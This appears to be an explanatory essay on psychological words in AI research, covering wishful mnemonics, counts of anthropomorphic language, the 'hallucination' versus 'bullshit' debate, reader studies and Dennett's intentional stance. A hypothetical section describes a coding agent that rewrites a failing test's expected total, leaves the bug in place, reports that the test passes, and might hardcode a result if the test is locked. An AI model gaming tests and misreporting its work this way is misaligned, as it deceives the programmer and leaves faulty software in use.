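# Psychological Words in AI Research: Hallucination, Deception, Wanting and the Intentional Stance

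## How AI research came to use psychological words, and the first calls for care

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as thoughts, feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. AI researchers do it whenever they write that a program "knows" an answer, "wants" a reward or "deceives" a user. Such words are called mentalistic because they ordinarily refer to a mental state or act. Researchers and philosophers have argued for half a century about whether they belong in descriptions of machines, and the spread of programs that produce fluent language has made the argument more pressing.

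Writers use mentalistic words in three ways, which are literal, technical and as-if. The literal use makes a claim about a mind, as when Blake Lemoine, who worked with the chatbot LaMDA at Google, called it sentient in 2022. The technical use gives the word a new, narrow meaning. An engineer who writes that a program "learned" to sort photographs means that a procedure adjusted the program's numbers until its errors fell. The as-if use is a convenient description that makes no claim about a mind. A chess player may say that the computer "wants" to protect its queen because that is the quickest way to predict its next move. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, taking it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called the practice the intentional stance. Writers often do not say which use they intend. Watson (2019)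 observed in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence* that when people speak of machines that think, learn and infer, it is not always clear whether they mean it literally.

Most of the recent argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In training, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, using a vast quantity of text, so that it gives a high probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. Developers then usually adjust it further towards responses that people have rated highly. To produce text, the program calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one partly by chance, adds it to the text so far and repeats. Shardlow and Przybyła (2024), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, give the example of asking a model which city has the world's oldest train station. The model may well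 produce "Manchester", which is right, but they say it does so because those words often occurred together in the training text, and that it does not know what a train station is. Freire and colleagues note that others accept much the same account of the mechanism but still allow the model a limited, "instrumental" sort of knowledge.

### Borrowed words

AI researchers have used psychological words since the field began. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, trace this vocabulary to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge machines by their conversation, and to the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers coined the name "artificial intelligence" and set out to solve problems "now reserved for humans". Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising machines and computerising minds*, attribute it to conceptual borrowing, in which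 a new discipline takes some of the technical terms it needs from neighbouring disciplines. AI researchers took so many from the sciences of mind and brain that they ended up describing computers as brains with psychological properties.

Borrowing a word can do harm if the word keeps its old implications, and Drew McDermott (1976) complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that this often happened in AI. He was criticising the way researchers used mnemonics, the names programmers give to pieces of code as reminders of their purpose. A computer runs a loop in the same way whatever its name, so calling a program's main loop UNDERSTAND adds nothing to what the program does. Yet readers may take the name as evidence that the program understands, and the researcher is the most likely to be fooled. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who uses one assumes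 what the research was supposed to show. He advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 instead and see whether anyone, including the researcher, still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

McDermott's advice still lets researchers use the word "understand" if they can justify it. The advice is harder to follow with a language model, because no programmer wrote a loop for understanding, so there is no label in the code to change. The wishful names appear instead in what researchers and journalists write about the system. Tech Policy Press' *We need to talk about how we talk about AI* applies McDermott's complaint to that writing, including verbs such as "think" and "recognize" and nouns such as "reasoning" and "skills". It also objects to "ignore", since only something that could pay attention can ignore anything. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar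 complaint in 1985, writing that anthropomorphism was so common in computing that many of his colleagues no longer saw how much damage it did.

### Which words need care

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, the Cambridge researchers Shevlin and Halina (2019) divided the psychological words used in AI into three groups. Words such as "memory" and "reinforcement" have separate histories in psychology and computing, and readers are unlikely to confuse the two senses. Words such as "learning" and "behaviour" belong to both fields but are too broad to be worth arguing over. Shevlin and Halina asked for caution with the third group, which includes "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind". They called these "rich psychological terms" because each has a long and contested history in cognitive science, and scientists still dispute when they may apply it even to animals.

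That history gives their first reason for care, which is clear communication between sciences. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as goals, knowledge and beliefs to others, and in 1978 the psychologists Premack and Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have it. Researchers soon found that a subject could pass the usual tests in more than one way. In a typical false-belief test, an onlooker sees a reward go into one container and then leaves, and someone moves the reward to another. A subject will expect the onlooker to search the first container if it grasps the onlooker's mistaken belief, but also if it has only learned that others go to the container where they saw the reward put. Psychologists therefore designed harder experiments, including one in which a chimpanzee had to use its own experience of a pair of goggles to infer what a competitor could see. Shevlin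 and Halina reported that by 2019 a consensus was forming that chimpanzees attribute some mental states to others, though some researchers still disagreed.

The same ambiguity surrounds ToMnet, a "Theory of Mind neural network" that Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018. They placed simple simulated agents in a gridworld, an artificial environment made of squares, and trained the network only on the agents' behaviour. ToMnet could then predict the behaviour of new agents, and it passed traditional theory-of-mind tests, including a false-belief test. Shevlin and Halina say psychologists would call this behaviour reading, which means predicting what others will do without attributing mental states to them. Shevlin and Halina still count the study as a success for the borrowed term, because its makers drew on the work of cognitive scientists and in turn showed that behaviour reading alone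 can pass the traditional tests. Psychologists had suspected this but could not show it with animals, because nobody knows an animal's full learning history.

Shevlin and Halina state this lesson too confidently. It holds only if nothing in ToMnet works as a representation of another's belief, and they cite no inspection of the network's internals to show that. They themselves warn that neural networks may be opaque even to the people who build them.

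Shevlin and Halina give the warning as part of their answer to an objection. AI researchers, unlike students of animal behaviour, can examine the inner workings of the systems they study, so perhaps they are entitled to say what goes on inside. The systems' opacity limits that advantage. Shevlin and Halina also see a deeper obstacle in cognitive scientists' continuing disagreement about what underlies theory of mind or perception in human adults. Because of that disagreement, an engineer could know exactly how a machine reached its output and still not know whether the process deserves the same name as the human one.

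Their second reason concerns ethics and law. Many rich psychological terms are what philosophers call thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does. When researchers write of "intrinsically motivated" agents, a reader may suppose that the systems have desires and perhaps even moral responsibility. When they write that a system has "imagination" because it uses an internal model of its environment to learn, a reader may think of great feats of human insight. Policymakers and science journalists are badly placed to tell the technical sense from the everyday one. Shevlin and Halina appeal to researchers' self-interest rather than blame them for sensational reporting, since misreadings can lead to moral panics, ill-considered laws and, once the machines disappoint, funding cuts. They offered no experiments on readers to support this, but others have since studied the effect,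 including Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *How Anthropomorphic Language Impacts Public Perceptions of AI*.

Shevlin and Halina's third reason, by their own account the most speculative, is that a familiar word can hide an unfamiliar kind of mind. Their example is machine vision in 2019. These systems needed far more training examples than a person or an animal does, did poorly when moved from photographs to cartoons, and made gross errors on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them. They were also faster than people at classifying images, and more accurate at reading some medical scans. The word "perception" conveys none of these differences. Shevlin and Halina suggest that researchers coin new psychological terms for such capacities, as psychologists once coined "implicit bias" and "motivated reasoning", which later passed into everyday speech. The new terms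 might also be useful for describing octopuses or social insects. Several of the technical comparisons have aged, but the argument depends only on there being some important difference in mechanism, which is easy to accept. A more practical weakness is that Shevlin and Halina proposed no new terms themselves.

They also thought it conceivable that artificial systems would soon really have some of these capacities, so the words could apply literally. They saw this as a further reason for care, because even informed readers would then struggle to tell whether an author was using a word literally or in its narrow technical sense.

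### Brains as well as minds

A year later, Salles, Evers and Farisco (2020) argued in *Anthropomorphism in AI* that anthropomorphism also runs through the language of computer scientists, designers and programmers. Earlier writers had dealt at length with the public, especially with how people respond to social robots, but they said fewer people had asked what follows from anthropomorphism among researchers. They thought ethical debate about AI needs this conceptual work as well as practical rules. They focused on brain-inspired AI, which takes ideas from neuroscience.

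Pär Segerdahl, a colleague of Salles, Evers and Farisco at their research centre in Uppsala, set out the argument on the centre's blog. Brain-inspired AI doubles the anthropomorphism, because its practitioners project neuroscientific concepts onto machines as well as psychological ones. They speak of artificial neurons, synapses and neural networks as if computers had brain tissue inside them. The epistemic harms, or harms to knowledge, affect both fields. AI researchers may overlook what makes their technology fundamentally different from human intelligence, and may limit its development by treating the brain as the privileged source of ideas. Neuroscientists may uncritically adopt AI systems as models of how the brain works. Segerdahl also reports an ethical harm, irresponsible communication. The vocabulary itself seems to encourage exaggerated hope, since describing a computer in psychological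 and neurological terms makes it sound as though it already worked much as a brain does. Salles, Evers and Farisco accept that the two fields help each other, and want them to keep cooperating with clearer concepts.

Salles, Evers and Farisco share Shevlin and Halina's worries about hype and about hidden differences between machines and people, but the two groups differ over how much of the vocabulary is suspect. Shevlin and Halina treat "learning" as harmless, whereas Segerdahl gives it, along with "understanding", as an example of the language at issue. "Neuron", a word from anatomy, is on none of Shevlin and Halina's lists. The two papers also differ in emphasis on how AI should relate to neighbouring sciences. Shevlin and Halina urge AI researchers to engage more closely with cognitive science, because its experimenters have learned to test for a capacity before naming it. Salles, Evers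 and Farisco are warier of close ties, because they argue that the supposed kinship between AI and neuroscience already rests on an anthropomorphic view of the machines. The two pieces of advice are compatible if AI researchers borrow these sciences' standards of proof but not their vocabulary.

In 2026, Evers and Farisco wrote with Freire and colleagues that mentalistic words can be useful shorthand, provided that the writer makes the scope of these words explicit and distinguishes comparisons of function from claims about underlying capacities.

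### How common the language is

Ibrahim and Cheng measured the habit with an automatic method called AnthroScore. Take the sentence "The model understands the question". The program hides the words "the model", and a small language model, RoBERTa, estimates how probable "he", "she" and "it" would be in the gap. The score is

log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

so that anything above zero means RoBERTa finds a human pronoun likelier than "it". Ibrahim and Cheng counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above zero. They applied this to 158,847 computer science abstracts from 2023 and 2024 that mention a "system", "network" or "model". The share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and among papers on large language models from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection, the ACL Anthology of papers on language technology, it went from 5%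 in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue systems had the highest rates there, and papers on traditional topics such as syntax the lowest.

The upward trend is better evidence than the levels. The verbs most typical of high-scoring sentences include "understand", "mislead" and "hallucinate", but also "achieve", "demonstrate" and "require", which imply little about a mind. AnthroScore also misses many cases. *AnthroSet* (Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that, on some 600 hand-labelled passages, it caught about 11% of the cases in which a noun gives the machine a human role, such as "AI coach", and 2% of possessives such as "ChatGPT's cognitive abilities". It misses them because it hides the whole phrase, including the words that suggest a human role or trait. Lonke and colleagues counted only scores above 1, so the lower cut-off that Ibrahim and Cheng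 used should miss fewer.

People who count by hand get different figures again. Shardlow and Przybyła read the first 100 abstracts from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the ACL Anthology. Of the 90 that dealt with language models, 36 (40%) used anthropomorphic terms, whereas AnthroScore gives 11% for the whole Anthology in the same year. They defined such terms broadly, counting phrases such as "the model solves the problem". They also proposed a scale that separates explicit cases ("the model writes a brand new article by itself") from ambiguous ones ("the model produces a summary"), which an expert would read correctly but a layperson might not. Lonke and colleagues report that Shardlow and other colleagues later applied this scale to 4,340 sentences from abstracts and news articles, and classed only 3.7% as explicit and 19.3% as ambiguous. Even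 trained annotators disagree about the doubtful cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two pairs of annotators in the AnthroSet study scored 0.39 and 0.22. Their scores rose to 0.92 and 0.60 once the researchers set aside every passage that either annotator had found inconclusive.

Part of the spread exists because anthropomorphic language looks more common when counted by abstract than by sentence. If 6% of sentences are anthropomorphic and are randomly distributed, about 39% of eight-sentence abstracts will contain at least one.

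Aune, Mackiewicz and two colleagues examined mental verbs in news writing about AI in 2025 and found little humanising language. "It's the exact opposite of what I was expecting," Aune told News From The States. Single articles can still contain a lot of it. Shardlow and Przybyła identified several explicit cases in the *Washington Post* report on Lemoine, including a chatbot "talking about" its rights, while Google's own paper on LaMDA mostly avoided such language. But the *Post* report was about a man who believed a chatbot was sentient. In the broader sample, Aune and her colleagues read the verbs in context and found that even one like "learns" did not always present the technology as a person.

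## The case for replacing "hallucination" and similar words

In AI, hallucination now means fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. The word has had other meanings in computing. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces its use in text processing to 1982, when it described "complete mis-analyses" that the system did not flag as errors. In image processing, hallucination was desirable. A 1985 paper used the word for a helpful intermediate stage of an algorithm, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade used it for a finished product, a sharp picture of a face that their program made from a blurred one by adding plausible detail. The picture could be useful even though the detail was invented. Popular accounts of the word's history usually begin with a 2015 blog post by a founding member of OpenAI. By 2023 the company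 was using the word in its technical writing for a chatbot's false statements.

The simplest objection to "hallucination" is that a system without perception cannot misperceive. In ordinary use, people hallucinate when they seem to perceive something that is not there. LaCroix and colleagues point out that a language model has no perceptual system and no experiences, so a model that outputs a fictitious citation has not misperceived anything. Some models now accept images, and whether they perceive them is debatable, but a citation invented in reply to a typed question involves no image.

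Another objection to "hallucination" is that it suggests a malfunction when the system is working as usual. A person who hallucinates has departed from normal perception, but a language model produces a false citation by the same process as a true one. This objection holds even if, as the word's defenders can argue, "hallucination" is now a technical term like "memory" and engineers know what it means.

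### Why some philosophers prefer "bullshit"

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, raised both objections in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They took their replacement word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay on bullshit. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post about the paper, quotes Frankfurt's central passage, which says that the liar and the bullshitter both pretend to be trying to tell the truth. The liar hides an attempt to lead people away from the truth, while the bullshitter hides his lack of interest in it. What the bullshitter says may well be true, but "his intention is neither to report the truth nor to conceal it".

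Hicks, Humphries and Slater noticed that Frankfurt sometimes counts speech as bullshit just because the speaker doesn't care whether it is true, and sometimes also requires an attempt to mislead people about the speaker's agenda. They call speech or text produced without concern for its truth soft bullshit if there is no intention to mislead in this way, and hard bullshit if there is. One of Frankfurt's examples seems to be soft bullshit. Fania Pascal, who was ill, told her friend Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She almost certainly wasn't trying to mislead him about how much she knew about the way such a dog feels.

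Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them. If it does have intentions, the best guide to them is what its developers built it to do, which is to produce text that resembles human writing. A system with that aim is also indifferent to truth. True sentences are often likely sentences, so the system will be right more often than chance, but a student who bluffs through an essay can also be right that often without caring about the truth. To the objection that a rock does not care about truth either, they reply that a rock does not produce meaningful sentences and nobody designed it to produce convincing ones.

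Hard bullshit would also require ChatGPT to intend to pass itself off as a speaker with beliefs and purposes. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think one can defend the claim that it does, because training resembles artificial selection, and some philosophers explain intentions as functions that selection has produced. They also appeal to Dennett's intentional stance, but concede that both arguments depend on disputed views of the mind. In any case, the people involved have intentions. A student who hands in a generated essay, for example, wants the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it.

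Hicks, Humphries and Slater's case for replacing "hallucination" is partly practical. Someone who thinks a chatbot hallucinates may try to fix the problem by connecting it to real sources. They reported that links to search engines and to the mathematical software Wolfram Alpha had brought only moderate improvement. Those results come from 2023 systems and provide little evidence about whether the approach works on later ones.

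### Five words for one invented citation

In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court brief, and most of the cases the brief cited did not exist. Each of the competing words implies a different explanation of a citation to a nonexistent case.

| Word | What it implies about the invented case |
|---|---|
| Lie | The system believed there was no such case and meant the lawyer to think there was. |
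| Hallucination | The system seemed to perceive a case that was not there, through a lapse in its normal working. |
| Confabulation | The system filled a gap in its memory and took the invention for a recollection. |
| Bullshit | The system produced a plausible case without regard to whether it existed. |
| Error | The output does not match the court records, for whatever reason. |

The journalist Benj Edwards proposed "confabulation". Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject it because they see nothing in how ChatGPT works that resembles trying to report what it remembers. "Error" is the only word of the five that implies nothing about a mind, but it is the least informative, since it covers a misspelt name as well as a fabricated judgment.

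Unlike the others, "bullshit" also applies to correct citations. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that the chatbot is bullshitting even when it is right. Their word therefore cannot fully replace "hallucination". An engineer who wants to know whether a new model invents fewer cases than the old one needs a word for the false outputs alone. "Bullshit" would fit both models equally well because it describes how they produce text.

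### Is "bullshit" any less psychological?

Fisher (2024) broadly agreed with Hicks, Humphries and Slater's comparison of language models to bullshitters, but worried that the word "bullshitter" might also anthropomorphise the models, which is the fault it is meant to correct. Indifference to the truth may itself be a state of mind, in which case a mindless machine cannot have it. Even if indifference is only the absence of concern, Frankfurt's bullshitter says things, and on the standard philosophical view a speaker needs intentions to say anything. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi", for example, have not greeted anyone. Mark Liberman's phrase on Language Log, "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", is one way to avoid the problem, since it suggests that the disregard for truth belongs to someone other than the machine.

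Fisher's solution was to redefine the word. She defines mindless bullshitting as responding to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement without first assessing whether it is true. This definition refers to a procedure rather than attitudes, so an investigator could check whether it applies. It also means that a model can stop bullshitting by comparing its draft with outside sources before showing it to the user, or by retrieving a statement instead of generating one, even if the source is poor and the statement is false.

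Fisher illustrated this with a question to ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, an event she had never heard of. In October 2023 ChatGPT gave a detailed story set at a garden party in 1992, and in November it replied that there was no record of the incident. She at first took this as a sign that the system had begun to check its answers, but other users could still get false accounts from similar prompts. Her example shows how hard it is for users to apply the definition, because they see only the answer, and a reply that there is no record can come from a check or from a change in which words are likely.

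Later research makes it harder to say that models are indifferent to truth in general. In 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared the models to students guessing in an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model with a 10% chance of being right does better by guessing than by admitting ignorance, and developers tune their models to do well on such tests. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

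p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points, and guessing on a hunch no longer pays.

This account weakens one half of the argument for soft bullshit. Hicks, Humphries and Slater inferred that any aims ChatGPT had would be to produce convincing text, but a developer who rewards right answers also selects for truth. The output still resembles bullshit, because the usual scoring rewards a confident guess over a blank answer. Hicks and colleagues give a similar example of a bullshitter, a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

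Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to measure the indifference in *Machine Bullshit*, also from 2025. They took the probability that a model internally assigned to a statement as a stand-in for its belief, and compared it with what the model told the user. Their Bullshit Index is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the internal probability and the claim. The index is near 1 when the model's claims bear no relation to its own estimates, and near 0 when the two move together. Because the formula ignores the sign of r, a model that consistently asserted the opposite of its estimates would also score near 0, which matches Frankfurt's view that the liar, unlike the bullshitter, keeps track of the truth. Liang and colleagues found that training on human ratings raised the index.

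Their result supports the word "bullshit" but not the reason Hicks, Humphries and Slater gave for using it. The three argued in 2024 that every output of a language model is bullshit because of how such models work. Under the 2025 measure, some models can bullshit more than others, and training affects how much they do. The measure also needs something inside the model that can stand for a belief, so this replacement for "hallucination" still relies on another mentalistic word, "belief".

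### Replacing the rest of the vocabulary

Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender want to replace far more than "hallucination". In a 2026 article, they sorted the anthropomorphic language in research papers, news stories and company blogs into eight categories. The examples in the table come from Glessmer's summary (2026) and Bender and Inie's *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026).

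| Category | Usual wording | Suggested wording |
|---|---|---|
| Cognizer (something that thinks) | image recognition | image labeling |
| Products of cognition | the model shows bias | the model reflects bias |
| Emotion | ChatGPT struggles to do something | none, since they hold that no emotional description would be accurate |
| Communication | answer | output |
| Agent | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
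| Human role | tutor, co-creator | a description of the tool and its function |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
| Biological metaphor | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

The substitutes are meant to describe what people use a system for and to make people the ones who act. Bender and Inie accept that the results can be long and clumsy, but see some benefit in that because it makes a writer consider what the technology does. Some substitutes are as short as the originals, such as "The students used ChatGPT," which also does not assume that the students got any help.

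Other changes lose information. Bender and Inie suggest replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output", which would also cover an insult or an overly long answer. They defend the broader term by saying that desirable and undesirable outputs do not differ fundamentally on the system's side, only for the people who interpret them. Evidence against the strong form of this claim comes from a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues detected many fabricated answers by asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much the meaning of its answers varied. The same process generates the text each time, but its statistics differ in a way that engineers can use. If "undesirable output" is the only term available, there is no name for that difference.

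Some of the substitutes are not neutral either. Bender and Inie propose replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", and consider it an advantage that the initials make an unpleasant word. This replaces a flattering association with an insulting one, and the same complaint applies to "bullshit". A writer who objects to "agent" because it prejudges what the system can do has some reason to object to these terms too.

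LaCroix and colleagues are less concerned with individual words than with how people exploit their double meanings. They coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a technically redefined word to evoke its familiar meaning while remaining able to deny that meaning. One of their examples is a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" leaves open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'", despite its title. Readers of the title take "reasoning" in its everyday sense, and the caveat makes it possible to deny that this sense was intended.

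On this account, disclaimers and scare quotes do not solve the problem and may be part of it, because they let writers deny that they meant the words literally. LaCroix and colleagues do not require an intention to mislead, only that the misunderstanding was foreseeable and that institutions reward the ambiguity with funding, press coverage and investment. They also argue that correcting the language is harder than using it. People accept "Language models hallucinate" without comment, but anyone who says that the models do not hallucinate must first explain that they are objecting to the word, not claiming that the models are accurate.

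LaCroix and colleagues object to technical words that spread beyond research, not to metaphor as such. They praise how psychology and computing have shared the terms "reward" and "learning", which helped neuroscientists explain the activity of dopamine neurons. But their charge does not require intent, which makes it very easy to bring. They apply it to "language model" and "bias" as well as "introspection", and almost any technical term with an everyday meaning could qualify. A term is harmful only if it actually misleads its audience, and they treat it as obvious and well documented that this happens.

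### Does the wording mislead readers?

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether anthropomorphic descriptions make people trust a product more. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two health diagnosis apps, and wrote an anthropomorphic and a plain description of each product. Each of the 954 participants saw one product in a pair described anthropomorphically and the other described plainly. They then answered one or both of two questions: which product they would personally trust more, and which would give its users better output. On each question, participants chose the anthropomorphic version 51% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 50% expected if the wording had no effect.

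People did show preferences in particular cases. In the first of two studies, they preferred the anthropomorphic pitches for recommender systems and personal assistants, and the plain ones for drones. The anthropomorphic pitches for the recommenders and assistants used "cognizer" wording, and people chose them about 56% of the time when asked about personal trust. When Inie and colleagues used that wording for tutoring and shopping apps in the second study, the share fell to 50%. The preference may therefore have had more to do with the products than with the words. The research is also a limited test of over-reliance, because nobody used a product and some participants said they distrusted both options and picked the one they distrusted less.

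Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, studied more than trust. Four groups read seven or eight pages of edited journalism and company writing, about either language models or recommendation systems, in either an anthropomorphic or a plain version. In the anthropomorphic version, for example, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the plain version, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited warnings about catastrophic risks from AI. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about blame for harms, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Of the participants, 815 passed the comprehension test.

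Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike ordinary significance tests, Bayes factors can provide evidence that an effect is absent or small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The warnings made readers' views of AI's effect on society more negative (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and lowered their confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). So a single reading session can change some opinions, and the content of the text mattered more than whether it used mentalistic words.

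The results on blame are less certain. Participants read about a harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours, and ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The combined data favoured the conclusion that wording had no effect on any of the three rankings. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's ranking but was inconclusive for the user and the AI. The warnings did not clearly change the rankings either, so they do not establish that the questions were sensitive enough to detect a change. Hou and colleagues also note that their participants were all English speakers in the United States, and that small effects might build up over years of exposure. Most people will already have read about machines that "think" before they join such an experiment.

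Blame is central to the case for replacement. Brookings argues that saying a system "decided" something makes responsibility look more ambiguous than saying a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Some experiments support a link between wording and judgement. Tech Policy Press cites research in which people associated the label "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than labels such as "decision support systems". In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Ziv Epstein and colleagues reported that describing an AI system as an agent instead of a tool changed how human-like people thought it was and how they divided credit and responsibility for an artwork. Epstein and colleagues described either the artist or the machine as doing the work, whereas Hou and colleagues varied many kinds of anthropomorphic wording at once. If that difference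 explains the results, a correction that names who acted, such as "the students used ChatGPT", is more useful than a replacement term such as "undesirable output".

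## Dennett's intentional stance as a defence of psychological words

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance gives researchers a reason to keep psychological words. Someone who adopts the stance predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, a word such as "wants" is justified if it improves the prediction, and researchers don't have to show that the machine feels any wanting.

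### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, the player works from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle but involves far too many variables, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will not reply. From the design stance, the player uses knowledge of the program and assumes that each part will do its job. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. The player can still use the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer will choose the most rational move, given its goals and its information about the game, and trying to work out what that move is.

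Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, an essay he reprinted in his 1987 book *The Intentional Stance*, gave the procedure:

1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs.

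The observer starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that assumption as circumstances require. Something unusual in the believer's history must explain a false belief, such as a lie from someone the believer trusted. The method rarely produces one exact prediction. In a typical chess position, it reduces the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

Dennett's claim grew stronger between the two papers. In 1971 he wrote that in defining intentional systems he was not claiming that they really have beliefs, only that ascribing beliefs to them helps people explain and predict what they do. That position supports only the as-if use of mentalistic words. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the method predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and he denied that anyone could draw a principled line between as-if and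 literal belief.

### A coding agent that edits the test

Suppose a shop's billing program cuts off fractions of a penny instead of rounding them. An order that should come to £23.99 comes to £23.98, and an automatic test fails. A programmer asks a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools for editing and running files, to fix the problem. The agent changes the expected total in the test to £23.98 without correcting the program, then runs the test again and reports that it passes.

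From the physical stance, an observer can predict that the agent will stop if its data centre loses power, but could not feasibly calculate the edit from the voltages in the chips. An observer who takes the design stance and knows the agent's software can predict more, including that the agent will run the test after each edit and that a write-protected file will produce an error message. If the developers rewarded the model in training whenever tests passed, the observer can also expect some kind of shortcut, though not this particular one.

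An observer taking the intentional stance can explain the edit in at least two ways. The agent may want the test to pass and believe that editing it is the easiest way, or it may want the program to be right and believe that the test is mistaken because the shop does not round its totals. These explanations predict different behaviour later. If the programmer locks the test file, an agent that only wants a pass may add a line to the program that returns £23.99 for this one order. If the programmer explains that the shop does round its totals, an agent that had misunderstood should restore the test and repair the program. The observer can make these predictions without tracing the model's calculations, and neither depends on whether the agent feels anything.

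### When a belief is a real pattern

Dennett used a thought experiment adapted from Robert Nozick to argue that such explanations are more than an aid for people who cannot follow the calculations. Martians with a perfect command of physics predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, without needing to treat him as believing anything. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who do not see this have missed something objective.

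In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) made the idea more precise with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot. If the dots form stripes, a short rule and a list of exceptions can replace the full list. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so a picture with nine wrong dots takes only the rule plus about 90 bits to describe. With enough random errors, the list of exceptions becomes as long as the full list, so the rule no longer shortens the description. By Dennett's definition, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it.

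Dennett then turned to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one simple rule. In principle, the grid can contain a working computer that runs a chess program. An observer could predict what the grid will do by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out White's best move. The second method takes far less work, though it sometimes fails because the program may play badly. The chess player's "beliefs" are a pattern in what the cells do, and they cannot be anything beyond that because nothing in the grid is hidden.

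On this view, the claim that the coding agent wants to pass is true if it gives a compact and reliable account of what the agent does across many tasks. One edited test is not enough to support the claim, because a plain record of the edit is just as short. McAllister notes in a discussion of Dennett's view that empirical data exhibit many patterns, and Dennett accepts that two observers could ascribe different beliefs to the same person, predict equally well overall and still disagree about a crucial case. There may then be no further fact that makes one of them right, which is a difficulty for anyone investigating whether an agent meant to cheat.

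### McCarthy's engineers and the thermostat

John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, made a similar case from an engineer's point of view in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He distinguished the legitimacy of ascribing a belief to a machine from its usefulness. The ascription is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. It can be useful even to someone who has the complete program, because the program's current state is usually not directly observable and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly.

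His most persuasive example is a fault in a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users. When someone reports that a program is not running, an engineer can ask whether the system wrongly believes that the user does not want to run anything, that the program has just run, or that the user's quota is spent. The engineer can often test these possibilities without knowing much about the system's inner workings. McDermott's complaint about wishful mnemonics does not apply to these mentalistic words because they identify possible faults, whereas calling a loop UNDERSTAND gives nobody anything to check.

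McCarthy also ascribed three possible beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot or OK). He admitted that this was partly a provocation, since anyone can understand a thermostat without them. It became his critics' favourite example, because the word "belief" seems to lose its meaning if even a thermostat has beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) quotes the philosopher John Searle, who called it his all-time favourite among exaggerated claims for the computer.

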